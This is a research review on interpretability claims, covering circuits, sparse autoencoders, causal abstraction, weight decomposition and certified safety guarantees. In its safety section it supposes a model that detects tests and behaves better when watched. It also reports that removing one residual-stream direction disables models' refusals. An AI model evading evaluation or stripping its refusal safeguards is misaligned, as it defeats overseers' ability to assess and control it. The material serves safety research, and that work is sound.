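Interpretability researchers disagree about what the parts are. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list four things that "feature" can mean: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, or a node in a circuit. They attribute this variety to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. Pieces of the weights are another candidate. Each choice involves an assumption about how training organises a network.

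| Candidate part | What it assumes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Training gave the architecture's divisions separate jobs | One block can serve many unrelated tasks |
| Neurons | Networks store information along the axes that neurons define | Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts |
| Directions | Networks store information in linear subspaces | The network may not use a direction that researchers can find |
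| Learned features | Only a few of very many features are active at once | Different training runs can give different features |
| Components of the weights | A network uses only a few of its mechanisms on any input | The result depends on how researchers define "few" and "simple" |

Heads and blocks are real divisions of the architecture, but engineers chose them before training, so their existence doesn't show that training gave each one its own job. The case for neurons is stronger in one respect, because an MLP block applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. This makes the neurons more than one set of axes among many. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) discusses this idea as the "privileged bases" hypothesis, and the idea that networks encode concepts as directions as the linear representation hypothesis.

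Researchers often find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, which found that a probe's accuracy on a property does not correlate with the property's importance to the model's task.

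### Circuits of heads and circuits of neurons

If every task had its own bounded circuit, the same circuit should recur whenever the model performs that task, and removing it should harm that task more than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both predictions on five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions.

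For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much every part mattered and kept the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits. They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with individual MLP neurons, using two gradient-based scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

Consistency was measured as the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity was measured by setting a circuit's activations to zero and comparing the accuracy a task lost without its own circuit with the accuracy it lost without the circuits of the other five tasks.

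| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are stable but barely specific to their tasks, while circuits of neurons are task-specific but unstable, and leave out nearly everything that matters on a particular prompt. The neurons therefore do not simply give a more detailed map of the same circuit. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave much the same result.

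Part of the overlap between tasks comes from how the researchers counted the parts in each circuit. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so the top 10 per cent is 24 parts, and under EAP-IG more than 90 per cent of the parts in its circuits were MLP blocks. Any two choices of 22 blocks out of 26 share at least 18, and removing that many blocks would probably ruin performance on any task. This can't explain the results for the Llama and Qwen models, though. Heads make up at least half of their circuits, yet the drop in performance on a task from removing its own circuit was between 0.6 points smaller and 2.7 points larger than the drop from removing another task's circuit.

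The choice of scoring method also affected which parts were included in a circuit more than the choice of task did. On average, two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had a Jaccard overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

Li and Subramani also looked for parts that only one of two tasks used. For most tasks, removing these parts harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the task that supposedly used them. Addition was the exception, since removing its parts reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. So a task can have parts that are largely its own, but this seems to be unusual in these models.

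A realist can reply that the shared parts are general-purpose tools. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head attended mainly to the start of the text, and the other two to whichever tokens mattered for the task. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may help models generalise. This fits the earlier argument that training gives parts broader functions than researchers usually study. It supports realism about the shared parts but not about a separate circuit for each task, since the tasks would mostly differ in how they used the same parts.

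### Features from sparse autoencoders

Learned features are an attempt to find parts that make more sense than neurons. The motivation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that researchers train to disentangle them. Its encoder φ turns an activation *a* into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and its decoder ψ rebuilds the activation from that list. In a common version, training minimises

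$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \psi(\phi(a))\|^2 + \lambda \|\phi(a)\|_1.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the total size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers choose λ and the number of latents. They then treat each latent as a feature and usually name it after the texts that activate it.

Li and Subramani repeated their study on Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 SAE latents per layer as the parts. The resulting circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, but their consistency was also low. It averaged 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons in that model and over 90 per cent for heads and blocks.

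The circuit for the IOI task contained 256 latents, and removing all of them left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent. But when the researchers removed the most important latents for each prompt, the correct name became far less likely. They concluded that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the indirect object differ from prompt to prompt. If so, no fixed set of features identifies the indirect object across prompts, although a fixed set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small seemed to do so.

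### Why the features aren't unique

The objective above doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the features the network uses. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions, and every input has one colour and one shape, each with strength 1. An SAE with six latents can learn one for each colour and each shape. Rebuilding any activation then takes two active latents, so the penalty is 2λ. An SAE with nine latents can learn one for each combination, such as "red square". If its directions also have length 1, a single latent with value √2 rebuilds the activation, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Both SAEs rebuild every activation exactly, but training the larger one favours "red square" even though the network represents red and square separately.

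Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs trained on language models find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They combined latents from SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching, and showed that the lists are incomplete. They also trained "meta-SAEs" on the decoder directions of other SAEs and found that a latent in a large SAE is often a combination of latents from a smaller one.

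Leask and colleagues advise researchers either to look for canonical units with other methods or to choose an SAE's size to suit the task. The second option is moderate perspectivalism about parts. A researcher who wants broad categories uses a small SAE, one who wants fine distinctions uses a large one, and both get correct answers to their different questions.

This defence doesn't work for variation between random seeds, because changing the seed doesn't change the question being asked. Paulo and Belrose reported such variation in their 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If different dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, we can't use reconstruction or sparsity to determine which one contains the network's own features. A realist could still treat the differences as noise and keep only the features that recur.

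Joshi and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of identifiability. If an autoencoder rebuilds activations perfectly, we can mix its latents in any reversible way, undo the mixing in the decoder, and get the same reconstruction. Sparsity rules out some of these mixtures, but not necessarily all. To separate the remaining candidates, Joshi and colleagues recommend adding evidence such as pairs of texts whose differences vary widely from one pair to the next. But if two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, always change together in the data, this evidence cannot separate them. The features researchers can recover therefore depend partly on how their data vary.

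### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction avoids having to name the parts in advance. It is a theory that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, and later Atticus Geiger and colleagues, developed to say when a network implements a given algorithm. Let *N*(*x*; *I*) be the network's internal state when it runs on input *x* under an intervention *I*, and let *A*(*x*; *J*) be the algorithm's state under an intervention *J*. A map τ translates network states into algorithm states, and a second map ω translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for all permitted inputs and interventions,

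$$\tau\big(N(x; I)\big) = A\big(x; \omega(I)\big).$$

In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and apply it to the algorithm. Mathematicians say that the two routes commute.

In one of Geiger and colleagues' tasks, for example, the input consists of two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm first computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For the input A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". Replacing the first result with the one from another input, D, E, F, F, where the first pair doesn't match, changes the algorithm's answer to "yes", because the two results now agree. If the network implements this algorithm, copying the right part of its state from its run on the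 second input into its run on the first should also change its answer to "yes". The score for such tests is the interchange intervention accuracy that Méloux and colleagues used on their XOR networks.

Which part of the network's state is "the right part" depends on an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations at each layer into new variables and assigns groups of these variables to the algorithm's steps. If the map leaves the activations unchanged, the parts are neurons. If it may only rotate or reflect them, the parts are linear subspaces. If it may be any reversible function, a part can be almost anything computable from the activations.

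Sutter and colleagues proved that this last option makes causal abstraction trivial. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some possible activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
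5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, as long as researchers only copy in values that arise on actual inputs. This is because the alignment map can perform the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network. Roughly, each input produces a different activation, so a sufficiently complex map can recover the input from the activation and compute what the algorithm would have stored at that step. After the intervention, the map can produce an activation that leads to the required output, which assumption 3 guarantees exists.

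The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and tested them on held-out examples. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for IOI, which checks the order of the names and picks one accordingly. Using non-linear maps, they matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They could also match it to the two smallest models, which never learn the task. In the task with two pairs, however, one algorithm stayed at around 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to maps that weren't powerful enough.

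The choice of map also changed where the algorithm seemed to be. With linear maps, agreement on the two-pair task dropped sharply in the network's third layer, so a researcher might conclude that the intermediate results are only in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps on the same trained network, the drop disappeared.

### What justifies a restriction on the maps?

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the triviality, and linear maps did give more sensible results, with the largest Pythia model approaching perfect agreement only as it learned the task. But the restriction needs a justification, and a realist has to base it on facts about the network.

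The network's architecture gives a good reason to start with linear maps when looking for a circuit's parts, and this reason doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Attention heads and MLP blocks read from the residual stream by multiplying it by matrices, so a later component can pick up a linear direction in a single step, while using information stored in a more complicated way takes further computation. However, MLP blocks can carry out further computation, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. A rule that allowed only linear maps would miss any part of the mechanism that relied on non-linear encodings.

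Researchers might instead justify linear maps by their track record, since these maps fail on random networks and work on trained ones. This record supports using them to test whether a network has learned anything relevant. It helps less in choosing between two explanations of the same trained network, because we don't know in advance which one should pass.

A compromise would allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers who used probes had the same debate and proposed several such penalties but, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it. Any penalty must specify how much added complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies, and this choice is much like the choice of the tolerance τ in the earlier account of circuits.

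Joshi and colleagues offer a way to be a realist without a privileged set of parts. On their structuralist reading, researchers can identify the structure that all equally good descriptions share, much as Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry. This seems a sensible position on what networks represent, but it gives little help to realists about circuit boundaries, because a boundary drawn among the parts would depend on the description even if the structure didn't. One direction in activation space may involve hundreds of neurons, so the same computation could need one part when described in directions and hundreds when described in neurons.

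### Splitting the weights into components

Some researchers are still trying to find the network's own units. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) criticises decompositions that fail to carve a network "at its joints", and proposes splitting the weights instead. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and any given input should need as few of them as possible. The method worked on toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes that it recovered those mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings, and introduces a successor.

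Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix approximately as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

Each subcomponent writes in the direction *U*<sub>c</sub>, in proportion to how far the incoming activation points along *V*<sub>c</sub>. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns.

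A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down, but it also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the researchers partly or fully remove the unimportant subcomponents, in any combination. They test random combinations and adversarial ones, which an algorithm selects to do as much damage as possible. This is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. If two subcomponents cancel out each other's effects on the output, removing both doesn't change the output but removing only one does, so both must count as important.

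The method split the model's 24 matrices into about 10,000 active subcomponents, and the model used 205 of them on an average token. The researchers found that most subcomponents do something recognisable. In the attention layers, subcomponents typically span several heads, which suggests that heads are not this model's natural units. They also used these findings to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts emotions.

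This is the strongest case for realism about parts, because researchers obtain the units from the weights and general text before choosing a task. It also answers Franklin-Hall's challenge better than most proposals, since dividing a network into blocks of layers would violate the requirement that few parts matter on each input.

But it is uncertain whether these subcomponents are the network's own units. When the researchers kept only those with an importance above zero, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The decomposition also breaks down under stronger attacks. The table shows how far the model's predictions diverged from the original's as the adversarial search took more steps.

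| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that complete robustness might not be desirable. If so, someone must decide how much robustness is enough.

The tests against known mechanisms are encouraging but limited. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, parameter decomposition can recover mechanisms in toy models even when these are spread across neurons, heads or layers. They also describe a toy model on which the simplest version of their objective would fail. It contains 64 small circuits in eight groups, and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits in each group add up to a matrix as simple as a single subcomponent, so minimising the number of important parts does not favour separating them, and the method would return eight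 parts instead of 64.

They therefore added a penalty on subcomponents that are active too often. Their full objective has five terms, each with its own weight, and they say they aren't confident that any of these choices is optimal. They could tell that the objective needed correcting in the toy model because they knew the right answer, which nobody knows for a language model. They concede in a footnote that one must first accept philosophically that such mechanisms exist in networks that aren't toys. If the mechanisms do exist, objectives that weight the five terms differently should converge on the same subcomponents.

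Even a complete list of the network's own parts wouldn't determine the boundaries of its circuits. To study how the model closes brackets or chooses between "his" and "her", Bushnaq and colleagues first had to prune its subcomponents down to those used for that behaviour. Someone has to specify the behaviour and how much of it the pruned circuit must preserve, as with any other circuit.

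## What each view implies for safety guarantees

A developer might use a circuit as evidence that a language model is safe. Suppose the model can detect when someone is testing it, and behaves better when it does. The developer could claim that a certain group of attention heads carries the information that a test is under way, that this information reaches the output only through those heads, or that disabling the heads removes it. After retraining the model, the developer could also claim that no part of it detects tests any more. These claims need very different evidence, and only some of them depend on where a circuit ends.

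### Four kinds of safety claim

Let X be the behaviour or information in question, *C* the set of components the developer has named, and *S* any set of components. Let μ<sub>S</sub> measure how well *S* carries X in a chosen test, and let τ be the score that counts as success.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Existence: some set of components carries X | μ<sub>S</sub> > τ for at least one *S* |
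| Exclusivity: X runs only through *C* | μ<sub>S</sub> ≤ τ for every *S* that shares no component with *C* |
| Removal: disabling *C* removes X | With *C* disabled, X occurs in at most a share ε of cases, over a stated range of inputs |
| Absence: nothing in the network does X | μ<sub>S</sub> ≤ τ for every *S* |

An existence claim needs only one example, which people can check even if they disagree about the circuit's boundary. A removal claim describes what the network does after one particular change, so it doesn't depend much on the boundary either. Exclusivity and absence claims cover every other set of components, and for these claims the three views require different things.

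| Claim | Boundary realist must show | Moderate perspectivalist must show | Strong perspectivalist must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | That the set works, though it may not be the real circuit | That the set works, for a stated question | The same |
| Exclusivity | That *C* contains the network's whole circuit for X | That no set outside *C* carries X, for any question that matters to safety | That this holds for every equally correct circuit |
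| Removal | That X disappears under the conditions that matter | The same, with the ablation, inputs and tolerance stated | The same, without choosing between circuits |
| Absence | That none of the network's own mechanisms does X | That no set does X at any relevant grain, contrast or tolerance | That this holds for every equally good division into parts |

In principle, realism makes exclusivity and absence easier to establish. If the network has its own list of circuits, a researcher who has gone through it is finished. A moderate perspectivalist has to search again for each relevant question, and a strong perspectivalist must also consider every tied answer. But realists can't use this advantage until they know their list is complete, and nobody has such a list for a language model. Until then, a realist who has searched with one method at one grain has no better guarantee than a perspectivalist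 who has answered one question.

The perspectivalist's task is also finite, because only the questions that matter for safety need answers. If a behaviour does harm only when it occurs in at least 1 per cent of conversations, nobody needs to find the components responsible for a millionth of it.

Before a negative result can show that X is absent, someone also has to choose a limit on what counts as carrying X. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that a search allowing very complex encodings might find X almost anywhere, while one allowing only linear encodings could miss it.

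### Disabling a set of components

Neither exclusivity nor removal implies the other. In an undamaged network, X may run only through the main pathway but survive when someone disables that pathway, because backup heads take over. Disabling components that are not X's only route can also remove X. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. The bird's singing breaks down at once if researchers briefly silence a certain song region in its brain, but it recovers over time if they permanently destroy that region. The brief silencing also disrupts regions downstream, which makes the silenced region look more necessary than it is.

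The remedy is to compare several interventions. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice planned a movement and made it after a delay. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area in one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the planned pattern afterwards. When they silenced both hemispheres, the pattern did not return by the end of the delay. Either hemisphere could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers couldn't have learned by silencing only one. Similarly, a developer who disables one group of heads and sees X disappear has learned about that group under that ablation, and would need to try other interventions to learn how the network is organised.

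A safety guarantee also has to last. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), pruning the neurons related to a concept often suppresses the concept without eliminating it, and the model may relearn it later. If a model's weights are public, a claim that a concept has been removed would therefore have to hold after further training by other people, as well as under new prompts.

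### How much evidence a claim needs

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Same behavior, different mechanism* when a finite number of experiments can establish a claim about how a network computes. They write the mechanism as θ and the claim as *F*(θ) > *c*, where *F* is some quantity that depends on the mechanism. A certificate is a rule for asserting the claim after enough trials, with a probability of at most α of doing so if the claim is false.

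Whether a certificate is possible depends on how different the results would look if the claim were false. For an experiment *a*, such as patching a particular set of heads, let *P*<sup>a</sup><sub>θ</sub> be the distribution of outcomes under mechanism θ. He and colleagues define the information distance as

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \; \inf_{\theta'} \; \sum_a w_a \, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big),$$

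where θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false, and *w*<sub>a</sub> is the share of trials that go to experiment *a*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one trial provides for θ over θ′ when θ is the true mechanism. The formula therefore takes the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, and the division of trials that deals with it best.

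If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. If it is positive, a certificate that is sure to eventually assert the claim needs at least log(1/α)/*D*\* trials on average. He and colleagues give an example with two small networks, one in which signals loop back and one in which they pass straight along a chain. At a certain delay after the input, both give the same outputs, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit, however, gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Safety researchers therefore have good reason to look inside models, since behaviour alone may provide no evidence for or against a claim about mechanism.

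The researchers test a claim about circuits by activation patching on pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ only in which name they repeat, so they have different correct answers. The researchers run the model on one prompt but replace the last-token outputs of the heads in *S* with the same heads' last-token outputs on the other prompt. The patch succeeds if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer, and μ<sub>S</sub> is the share of pairs on which the patch succeeds. The circuit size *M*<sub>τ</sub> is the number of heads in the smallest set with μ<sub>S</sub> > τ.

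The claim *M*<sub>τ</sub> ≤ *k*, that at most *k* heads suffice at threshold τ, is an existence claim, so one set that clears the threshold (a witness) proves it. The number of trials needed depends on how far the best witness's success rate is above the threshold. For τ = 0.90 and an error level α of 0.05, the table shows the minimum average number of trials at different success rates, calculated from the formula.

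| Success rate of the best set | Information per trial | Minimum trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.0102 | about 290 |
| 0.92 | 0.0024 | about 1,260 |
| 0.91 | 0.0006 | about 5,230 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the work an audit requires. Real audits took between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum work. The usual practice of measuring success on a batch of prompts and accepting the result takes less work but is much less reliable. With 100 prompts, it produced false claims 38 per cent of the time when the best set was half a percentage point below the threshold.

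### Two or three heads

When He and colleagues applied this test to the IOI task, GPT-2 small needed three heads at a threshold of 0.9. Five models with the same architecture, differing from one another only in random seed, needed two each. All six were at least 98.9 per cent accurate. At a threshold of 0.95, some of the five needed two heads and others three. One went from two to three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy hardly changed.

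Three heads are far fewer than the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but the two results don't conflict. Copying a head's output from another prompt also copies the results of the earlier computation that produced it, including the detection of the repeated name. "Three heads suffice" therefore means that three heads can switch the answer at the last token, but not that they could compute it alone. The certificate holds only for this intervention, this threshold, and pairs of prompts drawn in the same way.

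These results give some support to moderate perspectivalism. Once He and colleagues had fixed the question, they found only one smallest sufficient set among the 14 heads they considered most influential in each model. In each of the five models that needed two heads, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs reached 0.9. But this shows uniqueness only for the smallest set of whole heads, patched at one position. Researchers who looked for larger circuits made of edges found many that did equally well.

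The researchers then audited seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, recalling capital cities, and multiple-choice questions. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and ran a pilot study. Before the live tests, they registered their claims and how many interventions they expected to need, as is done for clinical trials. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89 per cent of these counts fell within the registered range.

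Three models from one family recalled capitals with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models needed three. Anyone who certified one of these models couldn't simply transfer the claim to the others, even though they behave almost identically on the task.

### The cost of ruling out other sets

"Exactly three heads" means that some set of three heads suffices and no smaller set does, and the second part requires evidence about every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. He and colleagues certified all 118 claims of this kind that they tested, so claims about every set can be established when the sets are small.

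Even the smallest model in which the audit covered every pair has 336 heads, which form 56,280 pairs, about 6.3 million triples and more than 10<sup>101</sup> sets of any size. An absence claim would require testing all these sets, or a reason why most don't need it. It would also have to cover MLP blocks and earlier token positions, which the audit left out.

He and colleagues used the same approach for a safety mechanism. Other researchers had reported that models rely on a single direction in the residual stream to refuse harmful requests. For each of five models, He and colleagues used 120 to 200 tests to certify that there is a residual-stream direction whose removal makes the model refuse fewer than 10 per cent of harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from 65–91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. They conclude that refusals depend on one direction.

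This is a removal claim, and the evidence for it is strong. The certificate doesn't establish an exclusivity claim, because other directions could have the same effect and the model may also need other parts of the mechanism to refuse. The researchers also counted a response as a refusal only if one of a list of phrases appeared in its first 12 tokens. The removal claim is enough to show a developer that someone could disable the model's refusals, but protecting this one direction would not show that the model was safe.

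### Circuits that survive changes to the data

A different kind of guarantee concerns whether slightly different examples would have produced the same circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) start with any algorithm that finds circuits and any set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles. They delete each example with probability *p*, run the algorithm on what remains, and repeat this many times. They certify a component as in the circuit if it appears in more than a share *v* of the resulting circuits, and as out if it is missing from more than a share *v*. Otherwise they abstain and leave the component out of the circuit.

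They prove that, with high confidence, a certified decision would stay the same after any *r* or fewer additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - v)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

For instance, with *v* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.9, the decision survives any four changes. Protecting against nine requires raising *p* to 0.95, so a run on 100 examples would use only about five. More protection therefore means searching for circuits with less data. In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were often smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. For example, a circuit for African crocodiles kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped some that respond to birds.

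One explanation for why repeated searches disagree is that each sample of prompts is noisy, and this method addresses that noise directly. But the guarantee covers only what the chosen algorithm would do with other data, so the circuit still omits anything the algorithm always overlooks. The method can also abstain on both of two equivalent pathways, much as Parekh's core of stable edges can omit both. That is appropriate for a researcher who wants stable components, but it can't support a claim that X runs only through the certified ones.

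### Proofs that cover every input in a range

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace samples with mathematical proof. They use neural network verification, in which a program tries to prove that no input within a given range can produce a forbidden output. To compare a circuit with the full network, they join the two into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. The verifier then checks whether their outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ.

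If *f*<sub>G</sub> is the full network, *f*<sub>C</sub> the circuit, α the fixed values given to the components outside it, and *Z* a continuous range of inputs, the guarantee is

$$\|f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

A second kind of guarantee holds for fixed inputs and for every replacement value the network could produce on a range of inputs, so it depends less on a particular ablation.

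Hadad and colleagues tested small image classifiers, with individual neurons or image filters as the parts. When they checked circuits only on sampled inputs, between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of the circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole range, depending on the dataset. All the circuits found with proofs did. These had about one to three more parts on average, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second. They acknowledge that current verification techniques can't yet handle the most advanced models.

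Their guarantee covers every *input* in a range, which is easy to confuse with a guarantee about every *circuit*. Even a perfect proof that one circuit matches the network leaves open whether another would match it equally well. Their toy network, which combines six parts with XOR and always outputs *x*₂, illustrates different kinds of minimality. One part computes *x*₂ alone, two compute *x*₁, two compute "*x*₁ XOR *x*₂", and the last always gives 0. The part that computes *x*₂ is the smallest faithful circuit. But combining either copy of *x*₁ with either copy of "*x*₁ XOR *x*₂" also gives *x*₂, and removing anything from such a pair breaks it. So there are five circuits from which no part can be removed without changing the output, and only the requirement of smallest size picks out one.

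A result in the same paper could help a strong perspectivalist make safety claims without choosing between such circuits. A set of parts is a blocking set if removing it leaves no faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest blocking set is the smallest set that shares at least one part with every faithful circuit. With two redundant pathways, *a* and *b*, the faithful circuits are {*a*}, {*b*} and {*a*, *b*}, and the smallest blocking set is {*a*, *b*}. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour has to remove both pathways, whichever circuit they regard as correct.

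The proof assumes that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary measures of faithfulness may violate this assumption in GPT-2 small, since adding a negative name mover can lower a circuit's score. A network can also differ from the original by more than δ and still do X to a harmful degree, so a blocking set for faithfulness isn't necessarily a blocking set for harm. A safety researcher would have to define a circuit's success as producing the harmful behaviour.

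The three guarantees cover different kinds of variation.

| Work | What the guarantee covers | What the researchers hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Chance variation in which prompts the tests use | Threshold, intervention, kind of part, source of the prompts |
| Anani and colleagues | Any small number of changes to the examples | Search algorithm with its settings, kind of part, voting rule |
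| Hadad and colleagues | Every input, or every replacement value, in a continuous range | Network graph, range, tolerance, measure of the difference |

A realist may see the right-hand column as a list of shortcomings to remove one at a time. A moderate perspectivalist sees much of it as part of the question the certificate answers, so a certificate that omitted it would be incomplete. Both can use the certificates as they stand, and they would disagree only if someone dropped the conditions and spoke of *the* certified circuit.

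### From a certificate to an explanation

A certified set of heads may still leave us without an explanation of what the heads do. Hu and colleagues argue that interpretability needs a general logic for getting from experimental results to claims about mechanisms. They start from the principle that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, then propose five more:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis.
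2. Distinguish information that is present in the network from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
4. Distinguish knowing what each component does from knowing how they depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same when the conditions or the model change, and use this to reconsider what to study.

Hu and colleagues treat these as steps that researchers repeat and revise. The tests on refusal, for example, show that a direction matters. To learn what it does, researchers would have to propose a role, such as signalling that a request is harmful, and predict what else should change when they alter the direction. If it signals harm, altering it should also affect the model's answers when asked whether a request is harmful. If it only triggers the wording of a refusal, those answers should stay the same.

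The proposal fits moderate perspectivalism well, because Hu and colleagues say the right object of study depends partly on the phenomenon. Their last principle also suits realists who look for structure that recurs across models. But the principles don't include a rule for how much evidence is enough at each step. A developer filing a safety claim would still need a threshold like the ones He and colleagues specify.

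### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 11 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to write technical documentation before they put a system on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. Providers must describe the system's general logic, its architecture, and the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. They must also cover the data, human oversight arrangements, limitations and foreseeable risks, and include the testing procedures and metrics with dated and signed test reports.

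These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. *The National Law Review* reported the new dates that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

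Annex IV does not require a circuit, and a provider can explain a system's general logic without one. If a provider did include a circuit, it would fit most naturally among the test reports. For example, the provider could report that at most three attention heads suffice to switch a certain answer at a threshold of 0.9, and attach the intervention, the prompts and the error level so that another laboratory could check the result.

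It would be harder to present a circuit as the system's general logic, because a circuit normally covers one behaviour and a recruitment system might rely on thousands. Statements about the circuit's location or size may also fail Mahale's filability test, because other defensible methods would yield different ones. A moderate perspectivalist would advise the provider to file the question with the answer. A strong perspectivalist would add that the provider should mention any equally good circuits it knows of.

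The most useful claims for a regulator are often the hardest to prove. Suppose a provider wants to show that an applicant's sex doesn't affect the system's ranking. Finding and disabling heads that carry information about sex would support a removal claim, but the information might also reach the output by another route. The provider could test for an effect more directly by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in details that reveal the applicant's sex and comparing their rankings. A circuit might then help explain a difference the tests found, but it could hardly replace the tests.

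### What practitioners expect from interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for strong guarantees. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. He argues that this would help researchers distinguish hypotheses that behaviour alone can't separate, such as those about whether a model is scheming. He also argues that an alignment method is more likely to keep working on future systems if people know why it works. He sees progress as finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour under increasingly strict tests, and acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

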